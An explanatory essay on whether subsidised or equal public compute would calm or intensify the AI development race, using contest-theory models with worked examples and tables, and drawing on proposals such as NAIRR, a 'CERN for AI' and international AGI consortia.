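# Would equal access to public compute calm or intensify the AI race?

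## Public compute, racing and the terms of the question

Public compute is computing power that one or more governments fund or provide and allot to users free or below the market price. In AI policy, "compute" covers the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train, test and run AI models. The most capable models need so much of it that few organisations can afford it. Governments and campaigners have proposed two broad remedies: national research resources, which open state-funded computing to researchers and sometimes to small firms, and international consortia, in which several countries build AI together. Supporters disagree about how these schemes would affect the competition among AI developers, the so-called AI race.

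Supporters of national computing resources often promise a stronger position in the AI race. In April 2026 four US senators reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, which would write into law the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing, data and training for American researchers (Young, 2026). Senator Todd Young, one of the four, argued in their joint statement that the United States "cannot cede leadership in AI development to China" (Heinrich, *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*). British ministers use similar language in the foreword to the government's *UK Compute Roadmap*, which promises to "secure the UK's leadership in the age of AI".

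Supporters of consortia more often promise a calmer race. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. Forethought argues that an international project is more likely than regulated private enterprise to end up with a monopoly, which "could reduce racing and leave more time to manage misalignment" (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend). Miles Brundage makes a similar case in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European countries run jointly. He reasons that one project far ahead of all the others would be able to slow down when safety requires it.

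The camps are less clearly divided than this suggests. When the think tank ICFG argued for a European CERN for AI, its researcher Bálint Pataki wanted Europe to move faster, calling the scheme possibly the "last chance for the EU to catch up" with foreign developers. In the Senate statement, Cory Booker, another sponsor of the NAIRR bill, talks less about China than about keeping a few large companies from shaping all AI research. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a study of public compute for the Ada Lovelace Institute, see a tension between national competitiveness and broader access. Part of the difficulty is that there are two races, one between companies and one between countries, and a government may make competition between its own companies more equal to help the country win the international race.

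### Why frontier AI depends on compute

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. To make one, developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. During training, a computer processes a very large amount of data and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. A larger model or more data requires more arithmetic. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note that general performance improves predictably as developers apply more compute. This predictability is a large part of why companies keep buying it.

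The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Chips have become about 49 percent better value each year since 2023, but compute use has grown much faster, so training costs still rise 3.5-fold annually. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, spent 433 million dollars on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly 10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

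A lead in compute can also reinforce itself. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more infrastructure. Researchers outside the large companies can still study small models and efficient methods, but they may be unable to check the companies' claims about the largest systems.

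Governments focus on compute because it is physical. Sastry and colleagues point out that officials can detect large installations, measure what they do and deny people access to them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to control. This makes compute convenient to distribute, but two developers with identical data centres can still differ greatly in capability if one has better algorithms or staff.

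### Two families of proposal

A national research resource serves many users in one country, each with their own project. Examples include NAIRR, whose pilot began in 2024 under the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and Britain's AI Research Resource. Most users are academics, and the typical project needs a small cluster of chips, far fewer than training a frontier model requires.

An international consortium pools several countries' money, chips and staff in a common project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest version, in which MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI and member states would ban large training runs everywhere else. Other designs would let outside developers keep operating.

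These schemes affect a race differently. A research resource strengthens contestants who are behind or brings in new ones, while an exclusive consortium removes contestants. A consortium without exclusive rights might just add one large contestant. So the senators and the consortium's advocates could both be right about their own scheme, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

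### The race as a contest

In economics, a contest is a competition in which rivals try to win a prize by spending resources they cannot get back. Suppose two developers, A and B, each buy compute to train a model, hoping to be first and capture a valuable market. If A gets there first, it takes the market, but B has still used up its computing time.

A contestant's effort is the compute it puts into winning, and total effort is the sum across all contestants. Spending is effort multiplied by the price the contestant pays for compute. The distinction matters for a subsidy because halving the price lets a developer with a fixed budget double its effort without spending more.

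A contest success function is the formula that turns everyone's effort into each contestant's chance of winning. The standard one for two rivals is

$$p_1 = \frac{x_1^r}{x_1^r + x_2^r}$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two efforts, $p_1$ is the first contestant's chance of winning, and $r$ is the decisiveness of the contest: how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. Say A puts in 60 units of compute and B puts in 40. At $r = 0$ effort makes no difference and each has a 50 percent chance. At $r = 1$ the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of compute is one ticket, so A's chance is 60 percent. At $r = 2$ it is 69 percent and at $r = 10$ it is 98 percent. As $r$ grows without limit, the developer with more compute wins for certain, however slim the lead.

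In their survey of this literature, *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023) note that $p_1$ can also represent a share of a prize that the rivals divide. That interpretation may suit AI better, since several companies can sell models at once.

Nobody has measured $r$ directly for the AI race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing labs with a related formula based on arrival dates. He has to infer the contest sensitivity by assuming that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then solving for the value that would make them choose to. Any conclusion that depends on a particular value of decisiveness also depends on an assumption of this sort.

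Most contests have a leader, the contestant with the lower cost or the greater capability, and a laggard, the one behind. On compute alone, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI perhaps narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, with wide uncertainty, and Anthropic almost certainly well behind OpenAI. But Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year against OpenAI's threefold, so a laggard can gain ground without public help.

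Levelling is any policy that makes contestants more equal in cost, resources or capability. The discouragement effect in contest theory is a reason to expect levelling to intensify a race. A laggard far behind gains little from trying harder, because even a large push leaves it likely to lose, so it saves its money. The leader sees no threat and eases off too. When the laggard is closer, extra effort improves its chances more, the leader has something to fear, and both try harder. Chowdhury and colleagues find the evidence mixed, and in some settings unequal rivals try as hard as equal ones or harder. Still, the effect is common enough in theory that nobody can assume equality will calm a race.

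Public compute could also change how decisive a lead in compute is. If access came with a duty to publish results, for example, a lead might count for less because rivals could read what it produced, and every contestant would then have less reason to buy more compute. A single programme could in principle make rivals more equal and also make a lead less valuable, and the net effect on the race would depend on which change was larger.

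### Four measures of racing

Whether any of this counts as calming depends on what one measures. Most contest theorists imagine an organiser who wants more effort, as a sports league does. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the aim varies: a research sponsor may care only about the winner's effort, and in an election it may be sensible to keep total effort down. People worried about an AI race may want to avoid the greater effort that contest theorists usually count as success.

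AI adds a complication, because developers can use the same chips for different ends. Capability work is compute spent on making a system more powerful; safety work is compute spent on making it less likely to cause harm. Gan adds a third use, serving customers, which brings in revenue but advances neither kind of research. Four measures of racing follow:

1. Total effort on capability: the compute that all contestants together put into capability work.
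2. The leader's effort: the compute that the front-runner puts into capability work, which has most to do with how fast the frontier moves.
3. The share of effort given to safety: safety work as a fraction of capability and safety work combined. (The fraction can fall while the amount of safety work rises, if capability work grows faster.)
4. The chance of disaster: the probability that some contestant's system causes a catastrophe within a stated period.

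Forethought's own proposal would steeply raise the leader's effort but is meant to lower the chance of disaster. Member countries would ban frontier training outside the project, and the project would then fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. A developer with a commanding lead can stop for months at a dangerous moment without losing its place. Forethought concedes that the plan would bring AGI sooner but considers the extra control worth it. The plan therefore intensifies the race if we judge by the leader's effort, but it could calm the race if we judge by the chance of disaster and the pauses really happen.

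### What "equal access" could mean

"Equal access" is just as vague. Suppose developer A buys 90 units of compute a year and developer B buys 10 at twice the price per unit.

Equal access could mean an equal price. B would then pay what A pays and would probably buy more, but it might not catch up, because A may have more money or more to gain from each unit. Some existing policies address price without fully equalising it. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) reports that Chinese cities issue vouchers that cut the cost of compute by 40 to 50 percent for AI startups and research. The White House's 2025 plan for AI, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), proposes a better financial market for compute, modelled on commodity spot and forward markets, so that startups and academics need not sign long contracts with the largest cloud companies.

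Equal access could also mean an equal allotment, in which each developer receives the same free amount on top of what it buys. If both receive 20 units and neither changes its purchases, A has 110 and B has 30. The gap is still 80 units, but the ratio falls from 9:1 to less than 4:1, and the contest success function depends on the ratio. At $r = 1$, B's chance of winning rises from 10 percent to about 21 percent. But the purchases may well change. A could buy 20 fewer units, and B could stop buying its 10. Real research resources also don't give developers equal allotments, since they usually award time on scientific merit and mostly to people who are not competing at the frontier.

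The most demanding meaning of equal access is equal total compute, where A and B end up with the same amount from whatever source. A government could supply B with another 80 units or hold A down to B's level. The first option is expensive at today's scale. Matching Anthropic's compute alone would cost close to 40 billion dollars a year at its third-quarter rate of spending, if the government paid similar prices. If the totals are equal and a unit of compute is worth as much to B as to A, the formula gives each developer a chance of one half, whatever the value of $r$.

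## Contest theory when the laggard's compute gets cheaper

A developer that pays less for compute will usually buy more of it, and its rival will then reconsider its own purchases. Economists predict the outcome by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of purchases at which neither developer could gain by changing only its own. With two rivals and a raffle-like contest ($r = 1$), finding the equilibrium takes only a few lines of algebra.

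### How much each developer buys

Let $V$ be the value of the prize, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the prices per unit of compute that the leader and the laggard pay, with $c_1$ the lower. The leader's expected profit is its chance of winning times the prize, minus its compute bill:

$$\pi_1 = V\,\frac{x_1}{x_1+x_2} - c_1x_1$$

The laggard's profit has the same form with the subscripts swapped. The leader keeps buying as long as one more unit adds more to its expected winnings than the unit costs, and stops where the two are equal. Differentiating profit with respect to $x_1$ and setting the result to zero gives that stopping point, which economists call the first-order condition. For the two developers the conditions are

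$$\frac{Vx_2}{(x_1+x_2)^2}=c_1 \qquad\qquad \frac{Vx_1}{(x_1+x_2)^2}=c_2$$

Now add them together. The left-hand sides sum to $V$ divided by total effort, so

$$x_1+x_2=\frac{V}{c_1+c_2}$$

Putting this total back into each condition gives the individual efforts:

$$x_1=\frac{Vc_2}{(c_1+c_2)^2} \qquad\qquad x_2=\frac{Vc_1}{(c_1+c_2)^2}$$

Efforts are therefore inversely proportional to prices. A leader that pays a quarter of the laggard's price buys four times as much and wins 80 percent of the time. Both developers spend the same amount of money, effort times price, or $Vc_1c_2/(c_1+c_2)^2$, however unequal their prices are. This result depends on the model's assumptions that the prize is worth the same to both and that neither runs out of money.

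In a contest for a prize worth 100, if the leader pays 1 per unit of compute and the laggard pays 4, the leader buys 16 units and the laggard buys 4. Each spends 16, for a total of 32. If a government halves the laggard's price to 2, roughly what vouchers in Chinese cities do for AI startups, the laggard buys about 11.1 units and the leader about 22.2, and their total spending rises to 44.4. If the government lowers the laggard's price to 1, matching the leader's, each buys 25 units and their total spending reaches 50.

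The discount intensifies the race on two of the four measures. It raises total effort from 20 to 50 and the leader's effort from 16 to 25. The model includes no safety work, so it has no bearing on the other two measures. The leader's expected profit falls despite its extra effort, from 64 to 44 and then to 25, while the laggard's rises from 4 to 11 and then to 25.

The public bill also grows quickly, because the laggard buys more units when the discount is deeper. If the real cost of supplying the laggard with a unit is 4, halving the price costs the government 22 and matching the leader's price costs it 75. In the second case the developers spend another 50 themselves, so a total of 125 goes into a contest for a prize worth 100. If the laggard had been paying 4 only because its cloud supplier charged a large markup, some of the 75 would be a transfer, not a real cost.

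### Why the leader buys more too

The laggard buys more compute because the price it pays falls. The leader's price stays the same, but there is a change in how much an extra unit adds to its chance of winning, which is $x_2/(x_1+x_2)^2$.

If the leader has 16 units of compute and the laggard has 4, one more unit raises the leader's chance of winning by about 1 percentage point. That gain is worth 1, exactly what the unit costs, so the leader stops there. If the laggard has 11.1 units, the same extra unit adds about 1.5 points and is well worth buying. The gain peaks when the laggard also has 16 units, then falls back to 1 point when the laggard has 64. It is smaller in a lopsided contest for the same reason that an extra raffle ticket matters little to someone who already holds most of the tickets or hardly any.

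The laggard, by contrast, cuts back when its rival buys more. Facing a leader with 16 units, a laggard whose price has just dropped to 2 would want 12.3 units. The leader's best reply to that is 22.8, and the laggard's best reply to 22.8 is only 11.0. After a few more rounds, the leader settles at 22.2 and the laggard at 11.1, less than it first intended to buy. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, credits a 1987 paper by Avinash Dixit with the general point that more effort by a rival gives the favourite a reason to try harder and the underdog a reason to ease off.

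Fu and Wu (2020), in *On the optimal design of biased contests*, put the same idea in terms of odds. In equilibrium, a contestant's effort rises with the value it puts on the prize and with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its chance of winning. This product is 0.16 at odds of 80 to 20 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at even odds. In the cost model, each developer's spending equals $Vp(1-p)$, which is why it rises from 16 to 22.2 and then to 25.

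Read in reverse, this is the discouragement effect: raise the laggard's price from 1 to 4 and both developers cut back.

Much of the literature reached this result by varying ability instead of price. Chowdhury and colleagues list Baik's 1994 paper on two unequal contestants among several that found that total effort falls as the gap in ability widens, provided that each unit of effort costs the same as the last. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* has the simplest version, in which one contestant's effort counts for more but both pay the same price. Both make the same effort, which peaks at a quarter of the prize when their abilities are equal. With a prize of 100, each puts in 16 if there is a fourfold gap in ability and 25 if there is no gap. These match the spending figures in the cost model, because paying a quarter of the price or having four times the skill gets a developer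 four times as much for its money.

Nti's 1999 work, which Chowdhury and colleagues also summarise, gives a condition under which two unequal rivals both compete with a settled level of effort. The contest's decisiveness, $r$, must not exceed a limit that falls as the price gap widens. The limit is 2 when prices are equal, about 1.38 at a price ratio of 2 to 1, and about 1.19 at 4 to 1. When $r$ is above the limit but below 2, the laggard competes only some of the time. By narrowing the price gap, a discount can therefore also lead an occasional competitor to compete steadily.

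A government could overshoot by cutting the laggard's price below the leader's. At a price of 0.5, half of what the leader pays, the laggard would overtake the leader, buying 44.4 units while the leader bought 22.2, down from its peak of 25. Total effort would still rise, from 50 to 66.7.

### Levelling up is not the same as averaging

Total effort in this model is $V/(c_1+c_2)$, so it depends only on the sum of the two developers' prices, although how that sum is divided between them matters a great deal to each.

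Suppose the government taxes the leader's compute by 1.5 per unit and subsidises the laggard's by the same amount, so that both pay 2.5, the average of 1 and 4. Each then buys 10 units. Total effort stays at 20, but the leader's effort falls from 16 to 10. The developers' combined spending, including the tax and net of the subsidy, rises from 32 to 50. The tax raises 15, which exactly covers the subsidy.

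| Policy | Leader's price | Laggard's price | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total effort | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 32 |
| Halve the laggard's price | 1 | 2 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 44.4 |
| Bring the laggard to the leader's price | 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Average the compute that money buys | 1.6 | 1.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 31.3 | 50 |
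| Average the prices | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Bring the leader to the laggard's price | 4 | 4 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 50 |

In each of the last four rows, prices are equal, the odds are even and spending is 50, but total effort varies fourfold. A common price below 2.5 raises total effort above its starting level, and a higher one lowers it. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a similar finding by Runkel (2006) that raising the favourite's costs makes the contest closer but reduces total performance.

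Raising the laggard and averaging the two are thus different policies, and the difference matters to anyone hoping for a calmer race. Vouchers and research resources make compute cheaper for some users and leave the leader's price alone, so they belong with the second and third rows if those users compete at all. A subsidy could unintentionally move towards averaging if chips are scarce, because the laggard's subsidised orders may push up the leader's price. The size of this effect depends on how quickly suppliers can build more chips, which the model leaves out.

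### Drugov and Ryvkin's objection

Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) argue in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* that the discouragement effect is not a general rule, at least in static contests, where everyone chooses effort once and at the same time.

They open with an example in which inequality raises effort. Two contestants compete for a prize worth 1, and the one with the higher output wins. Output is effort plus luck, and an effort of $e$ costs $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$. The favourite has an advantage $\tau$, which multiplies its effort by $\tau$ and divides the underdog's by $\tau$. The difference between the two contestants' luck is equally likely to take any value from $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The favourite's chance of winning is then

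$$p_1=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tau e_1-\frac{e_2}{\tau}$$

The first-order conditions give $e_1=\tau$ and $e_2=1/\tau$, so total effort is $\tau+1/\tau$, which is lowest when the contestants are equal ($\tau=1$). Because luck is spread evenly, an extra unit of output improves a contestant's chances by the same amount in a close contest as in a lopsided one, so contestants lack the usual reason to try harder against a close rival. In an unequal contest, the favourite works more because its effort counts for more, and the underdog works less, but the favourite's increase is larger than the underdog's decrease.

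The example is weaker than it looks with these numbers. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, $\tau$ can be at most about 1.13, and total effort is then less than 1 percent higher than under equality. The underdog would also prefer to make no effort, if that were allowed. Both problems disappear when luck plays a larger role. If the difference in luck can range from $-2$ to 2, an advantage of $\tau=2$ raises total effort by a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.625, and the underdog still gains by competing. The principle therefore holds, but only when the contest is fairly random.

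Drugov and Ryvkin then sort the standard models into two classes, according to how a contestant's strength, which they call its type, enters the model. The test starts with two equal contestants and improves both by the same amount. If their efforts don't change, types are relative, meaning that only the comparison between rivals matters. Otherwise, types are absolute.

With relative types, equality is a natural benchmark, and in the common models total effort is either highest or lowest there. When contestants differ in ability in a raffle-like contest, total effort is highest at equality, so inequality lowers it. This is the discouragement effect. In the example with evenly spread luck, inequality raises total effort instead, which is called encouragement. There is no fundamental reason to expect one effect over the other.

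With absolute types, it is unclear what "more unequal" means. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that total effort in such a model depends on an average of the two types, and that the kind of average varies from model to model. To isolate the effect of inequality, you have to spread the types apart while holding an average constant, and the result depends on which average you hold constant. For example, two developers who pay prices of 1 and 4 make a total effort of 20, the same as two who both pay 2.5. That is less than the 31.3 made by two who both pay 1.6, a comparison that holds constant the average amount of compute a unit of money buys. It is more than the 16.7 made by two who both pay 3. For the usual family of averages, Drugov and Ryvkin show that some definition of greater inequality always lowers total effort and some other definition always raises it.

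They also dispute the usual account of the effect, in which both contestants cut their effort whenever the gap between them widens. They know of only one widely used model, apart from its mathematical equivalents, where this happens. With relative types, when two equal contestants become slightly unequal, one typically raises its effort by about as much as the other lowers it.

The 2020 version of *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* concluded that the discouragement effect "does not have a robust theoretical foundation". The abstract of the 2022 journal version is milder, calling the effect "not as generic and robust as often implied". Even the 2020 version allows that the models that predict discouragement may be the ones that fit reality, and that psychology could produce the effect where standard theory doesn't. The paper criticizes the use of discouragement as an all-purpose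 argument for equality.

### Where a compute discount fits

A discount on compute lowers the marginal cost of effort, which Drugov and Ryvkin class as an absolute type. The cost model passes their test for one, because effort changes with the cost level even when developers are equal: two who both pay 4 per unit buy 6.3 units each, and two who both pay 1 buy 25 each. So showing that a discount makes developers more equal isn't enough to show that they will race harder.

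A discount that cuts the laggard's compute price from 4 to 1 makes compute cheaper overall and makes the rivals more equal. Total effort rises from 20 to 50, but there is no single correct way to divide that increase between the two effects. If a first step brings both rivals' prices to 2.5 and a second cuts both to 1, total effort stays at 20 in the first step and rises to 50 in the second, so cheaper compute accounts for the entire increase. If the first step instead brings both prices to 1.6, equality accounts for about 11 of the 30 extra units.

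The result changes if we count money instead of compute. Spending depends only on the ratio of the two prices (the types are relative), so its rise from 32 to 50 comes entirely from greater equality. Measured in money, a raffle with price differences is the same as the raffle with ability differences, the only model that follows the discouragement story exactly. The standard argument therefore holds if the concern is how much money companies waste on the race. It doesn't hold for compute, which is probably the better measure if the concern is how fast AI advances.

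Defenders of levelling still have a good reply, because the prediction for a discount to the laggard doesn't depend on the general claim about inequality. Kirkegaard studies a broad family of two-player contests in which luck affects performance, including the raffle and the usual tournament models. Throughout the family, as long as both contestants turn effort into performance in the same way, a weaker underdog means less effort from both, while anything that improves the underdog's incentives makes both try harder and so raises total effort.

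When the favourite gets stronger instead, the gap between its effort and the underdog's widens, and total effort could rise or fall. In the cost model, halving the leader's price from 1 to 0.5 while the laggard still pays 4 raises the leader's effort from 16 units to 19.8 and lowers the laggard's from 4 to 2.5. Total effort rises from 20 to 22.2 even though the contest becomes more unequal. Kirkegaard agrees with Drugov and Ryvkin that inequality has no robust effect on total effort. There is therefore no single answer to whether equality in general intensifies a contest, but there is still a fairly firm one for the specific case of cheaper compute for the laggard.

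The condition that both contestants turn effort into performance in the same way may not hold for AI. Kirkegaard gives the example of a product developer who is better at unconventional ideas and whose results therefore vary more. An AI laggard that bets on an unusual method would be in a similar position, and the leader might not raise its own effort in response to the laggard's extra effort. Kirkegaard shows that versions of the result still hold when one contestant's technology is both more productive and more responsive to effort than the other's. That may describe a leader with better algorithms, but it would not cover a laggard with a risky method.

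Fu and Wu supply a different defence and a limit to it. In their model, an organiser can weight each contestant's effort at will, as a public buyer might favour small firms' bids. With two contestants whose effort has constant or diminishing returns, the organiser gets the most total effort by making the odds even. With three or more, this is generally not true. The contest that maximises total effort keeps at least three contestants active and gives each less than a 50% chance of winning, but their chances need not be equal, and the strongest contestant can end up the least likely to win. If the organiser cares about the winner's effort instead, the best arrangement keeps only the two strongest contestants and leaves the stronger one ahead. Frontier AI has more than two serious developers, so a perfectly balanced field need not produce the most intense race.

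In their survey, Chowdhury and colleagues give some reasons why the effect of inequality varies. They cite a 2013 paper in which Ryvkin found that differences between contestants increase total effort when the cost of each further unit of effort rises slowly, and reduce it when that cost rises steeply. If each additional batch of chips costs the largest buyers more than the last, AI may be nearer the steep case, where equality intensifies a contest. They also cite Bastani and colleagues, who found that inequality does not always discourage contestants who are unsure of their own or their rivals' skill, as AI developers often are.

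All of these models have developers choose once, whereas companies release new AI models every few months and can react to each other. Discouragement can then arise even between rivals who start equal. Drugov and Ryvkin describe contests with several rounds, in which a contestant needs a set number of wins. Another win brings the leader closer to the prize but at best gives the contestant behind a tie, so the leader has more reason to try. In some versions the trailing contestant gives up as soon as it falls behind, while in others, where losing carries its own penalty, it makes a final effort to avoid defeat. Research from the 1980s on patent races, which Chowdhury and colleagues review, found that firms try harder as the gap between them closes and that a large enough lead can drive the follower out altogether. If AI works like this, the timing of a discount matters as well as its size,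 because a price cut that would intensify a close race might do nothing for a developer that has already fallen too far behind to continue.

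## Contest theory when compute is given free, or to newcomers

Public compute is more often given as a fixed allotment than as a discount. A research resource awards a project a set number of free machine hours. Unlike a discount, an allotment doesn't change the price of the next unit, and its effect depends on whether the recipient already had all the compute it wanted. The examples below keep the raffle-like contest ($r = 1$) and the prize of 100, and every developer pays 1 per unit unless an example gives another price.

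### Crowding out

Suppose two developers with plenty of money each receive $h$ free units and then decide how many more to buy. If they buy $b_1$ and $b_2$, the first developer's expected profit is

$$\pi_1 = 100\,\frac{h+b_1}{2h+b_1+b_2} - b_1$$

The free units count towards winning, but developers pay only for the units they buy. The first-order condition is the same as in the discount model, with $h+b_1$ in place of $x_1$, so each developer still wants to use 25 units in all and buys $25-h$. With 10 free units it buys 15, and with 20 it buys 5. Total effort stays at 50 as long as $h$ is no more than 25.

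Public compute here crowds out compute that the developer would have bought anyway. Each developer's expected profit rises from 25 to $25+h$, as if the government had sent it cash. Its behaviour in the race doesn't change, because the value of a 26th unit depends on how much compute both sides use, not on who paid for it.

Drugov and Ryvkin include this case among their standard examples. In their version, the two developers' combined purchases fall by the total amount of compute they are given, however the government divides it. If one developer gets 20 free units and an equally matched rival gets none, the first buys 5, the second buys 25, and the odds stay even. Similarly, a weaker developer that pays 4 per unit and would otherwise buy 4 units buys 1 if it receives 3 free.

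Most of this literature counts only contestants' own spending as effort, and by that measure free compute calms the race. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a head start, a bonus added to a contestant's score, as a perfect substitute for effort in a raffle, so an organiser who wants effort should not give one. But free chips train models just as bought chips do, so private purchases could fall by 40 percent with no change in how much compute goes into winning.

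Once each developer gets more than 25 free units, there are no purchases left to replace. Free units cost nothing to use and still add a little to the chance of winning, so two developers with 40 free units each use all 80. Free units may also take time to crowd out purchases. A developer that has signed a three-year cloud computing contract can't cancel it when an allotment arrives, so the free units add to its purchased compute until the contract ends.

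### When the laggard has run out of money

Now suppose the laggard pays the same price as the leader but can afford only 4 units. Another unit would be worth about four times its price to the laggard, but nobody will lend it the money to buy one.

The leader chooses its own compute $x$ in response to the laggard's compute $y$. Solving its first-order condition, $100y/(x+y)^2=1$, for $x$ gives the leader's best response:

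$$x=\sqrt{100y}-y$$

When the laggard has 4 units, the leader uses 16. Free compute for the laggard moves the leader along this curve.

| Free units | Laggard buys | Laggard's total | Leader's total | Total effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |
| 12 | 4 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 60% |
| 21 | 4 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| 64 | 0 | 64 | 16 | 80 | 20% |
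| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

Free compute does not crowd out the laggard's own spending until its total reaches 25 units, because up to that point it wants every unit it can get. Between 21 and 25 free units, the laggard spends less of its own money, and total effort does not change. Beyond 25 free units, the allotment alone exceeds what the laggard would have chosen.

The leader increases its effort when its rival receives modest help and cuts back when the help is overwhelming. Total effort keeps rising in both cases, since it equals $\sqrt{100y}$. When the old leader has cut back to 16 units, the subsidised developer is the front-runner with 64, so the race is also faster by the measure that tracks the frontier. Anyone who expects overwhelming help to calm the race therefore needs another reason, such as public control over what the winner does.

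Deterrence also works only on chips the leader hasn't yet bought. With 25 units against the laggard's 100, the leader's last unit is worth 0.64. That is less than the purchase price, but a leader that already owns its chips compares that value with the cost of running them, or with what customers would pay for the same computing time. If both are below 0.64, it keeps all 25 units in the race.

The discount model also starts from 16 units against 4, but in that model the laggard buys only 4 because it faces a high price. Giving it four free units changes neither side's total, because the laggard stops buying its own 4. If the laggard instead buys only 4 because it is short of cash, the same gift doubles its compute to 8, the leader raises its own to 20.3, and total effort rises from 20 to 28.3. A government can't tell from purchases alone which situation it faces.

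#### Commitment and poverty

The examples so far assume that both developers choose at the same time. Data centres are large, public and hard to undo, so a developer may be able to commit first. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, finds that a favourite who can commit chooses more effort than it would in a simultaneous contest, and an underdog chooses less. In the example where the government halves the laggard's price from 4 to 2, the leader buys 22.2 units and the laggard 11.1 when both choose together. If the leader can commit first, its best choice is 50 units, the laggard buys nothing, and the leader's profit rises from 44.4 to 50. In a laboratory contest, Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, found that favourites who moved first overcommitted and that the rivals' combined spending used up more of the prize.

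The laggard can gain by committing to less compute. If the same laggard could credibly limit itself to 6.25 units, the leader would buy only 18.75, and the laggard's expected profit would rise from 11.1 to 12.5. *Asymmetric contests with liquidity constraints* shows that a tighter limit on the weaker side's funds can also raise that side's profit. A public allotment instead commits the laggard to more compute than it would have announced itself. The leader can't deter the laggard from using the allotment either, because the laggard has no reason to leave free units idle.

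The same paper finds that total investment is lower if at least one side is short of funds, and that more wealth for a weaker side that is short of funds always makes the contest closer. Both findings are consistent with the table above up to 25 units.

A more decisive contest usually draws more effort, but budget limits can reverse this. Che and Gale (1997), in *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained*, show that rivals with limited funds can use up more of the prize when a lead in effort counts for less. If the developer that used more compute were certain to win, a leader facing the laggard with 4 units would never need much more than 4 itself, and total effort could hardly exceed 8. In the raffle, total effort is 20. Che and Gale add that spending may understate the waste when contestants have to borrow.

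#### Does the leader have to respond this way?

The rising stretch of the leader's curve comes partly from the choice of formula. In the standard contest success function, whatever the value of $r$, a leader's extra effort weakens the laggard's returns. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, call this suppression and propose a formula that doesn't impose it:

$$P=\tfrac12+(x-y)\bigl(k-b(x+y)+axy\bigr)$$

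Here $P$ is the chance that the contestant with effort $x$ wins, $k$ sets the return to the first bit of effort, and $b$ sets how quickly returns fall. A leader's effort makes the laggard's effort less effective if $a$ is positive, which they call suppression, and more effective if $a$ is negative, which they call empowerment. Their example of empowerment is a research race with weak patents, where the leader's discoveries reach its rival through imitation, licensing and staff who change jobs.

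That description fits some of AI fairly well. When $a$ is negative, the cross effect, $2a(x-y)$, is negative whenever the leader is ahead, so a little more compute for the laggard lowers the value of the leader's next unit and the leader eases off. Modest help would then have the opposite effect on the leader from the one in the table. The model is static and reduces the spread of knowledge to a single number, so it can't settle which case AI is in, but the leader's reaction is less certain than the raffle implies.

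### Newcomers and the entry threshold

Public compute may also reach developers who aren't in the race. Suppose two incumbents each use 25 units and pay 1 per unit. A newcomer's first unit would be like one raffle ticket in about 50. It would add 2 percentage points to the newcomer's chance of winning, so it would be worth 2. Later units are worth less, so the newcomer stays out while its price is above 2 per unit.

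Cutting that price from 4 to 2.5 therefore changes nothing. Cutting it to 1.5 brings the newcomer in. Chowdhury and colleagues give the general formula in terms of how much each contestant values the prize. Rewritten for prices, with $n$ active developers, it is

$$\text{total effort}=\frac{(n-1)V}{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_n}$$

With prices of 1, 1 and 1.5, total effort is $200/3.5$, or about 57.1. The newcomer supplies about 8.2 units and each incumbent about 24.5. Entry into an even race therefore raises total effort but slightly lowers each incumbent's, whereas a discount for an existing laggard raised the leader's effort. Each incumbent's chance of winning falls from 50 to 43 percent, and its profit from 25 to 18.4.

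The threshold depends on how fierce the race already is. If the incumbents pay 1 and 4, they use only 20 units between them, and a newcomer can enter at any price below 5. If the government offers it compute at 2.5, the newcomer enters and the incumbent paying 4 drops out. Total effort rises from 20 to 28.6, but there are still two developers, because the programme meant to widen the field has replaced one small developer with another.

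Free compute has no such threshold. A newcomer that would never pay for a unit will use 10 if they cost nothing. Against the two equal incumbents, 10 free units raise total effort from 50 to 58.5, and each incumbent cuts back by only 0.7. Crowding out is small because the newcomer wasn't buying any compute. A gift that would only replace a well-funded developer's own purchases therefore adds almost its full amount to total effort when it goes to a newcomer.

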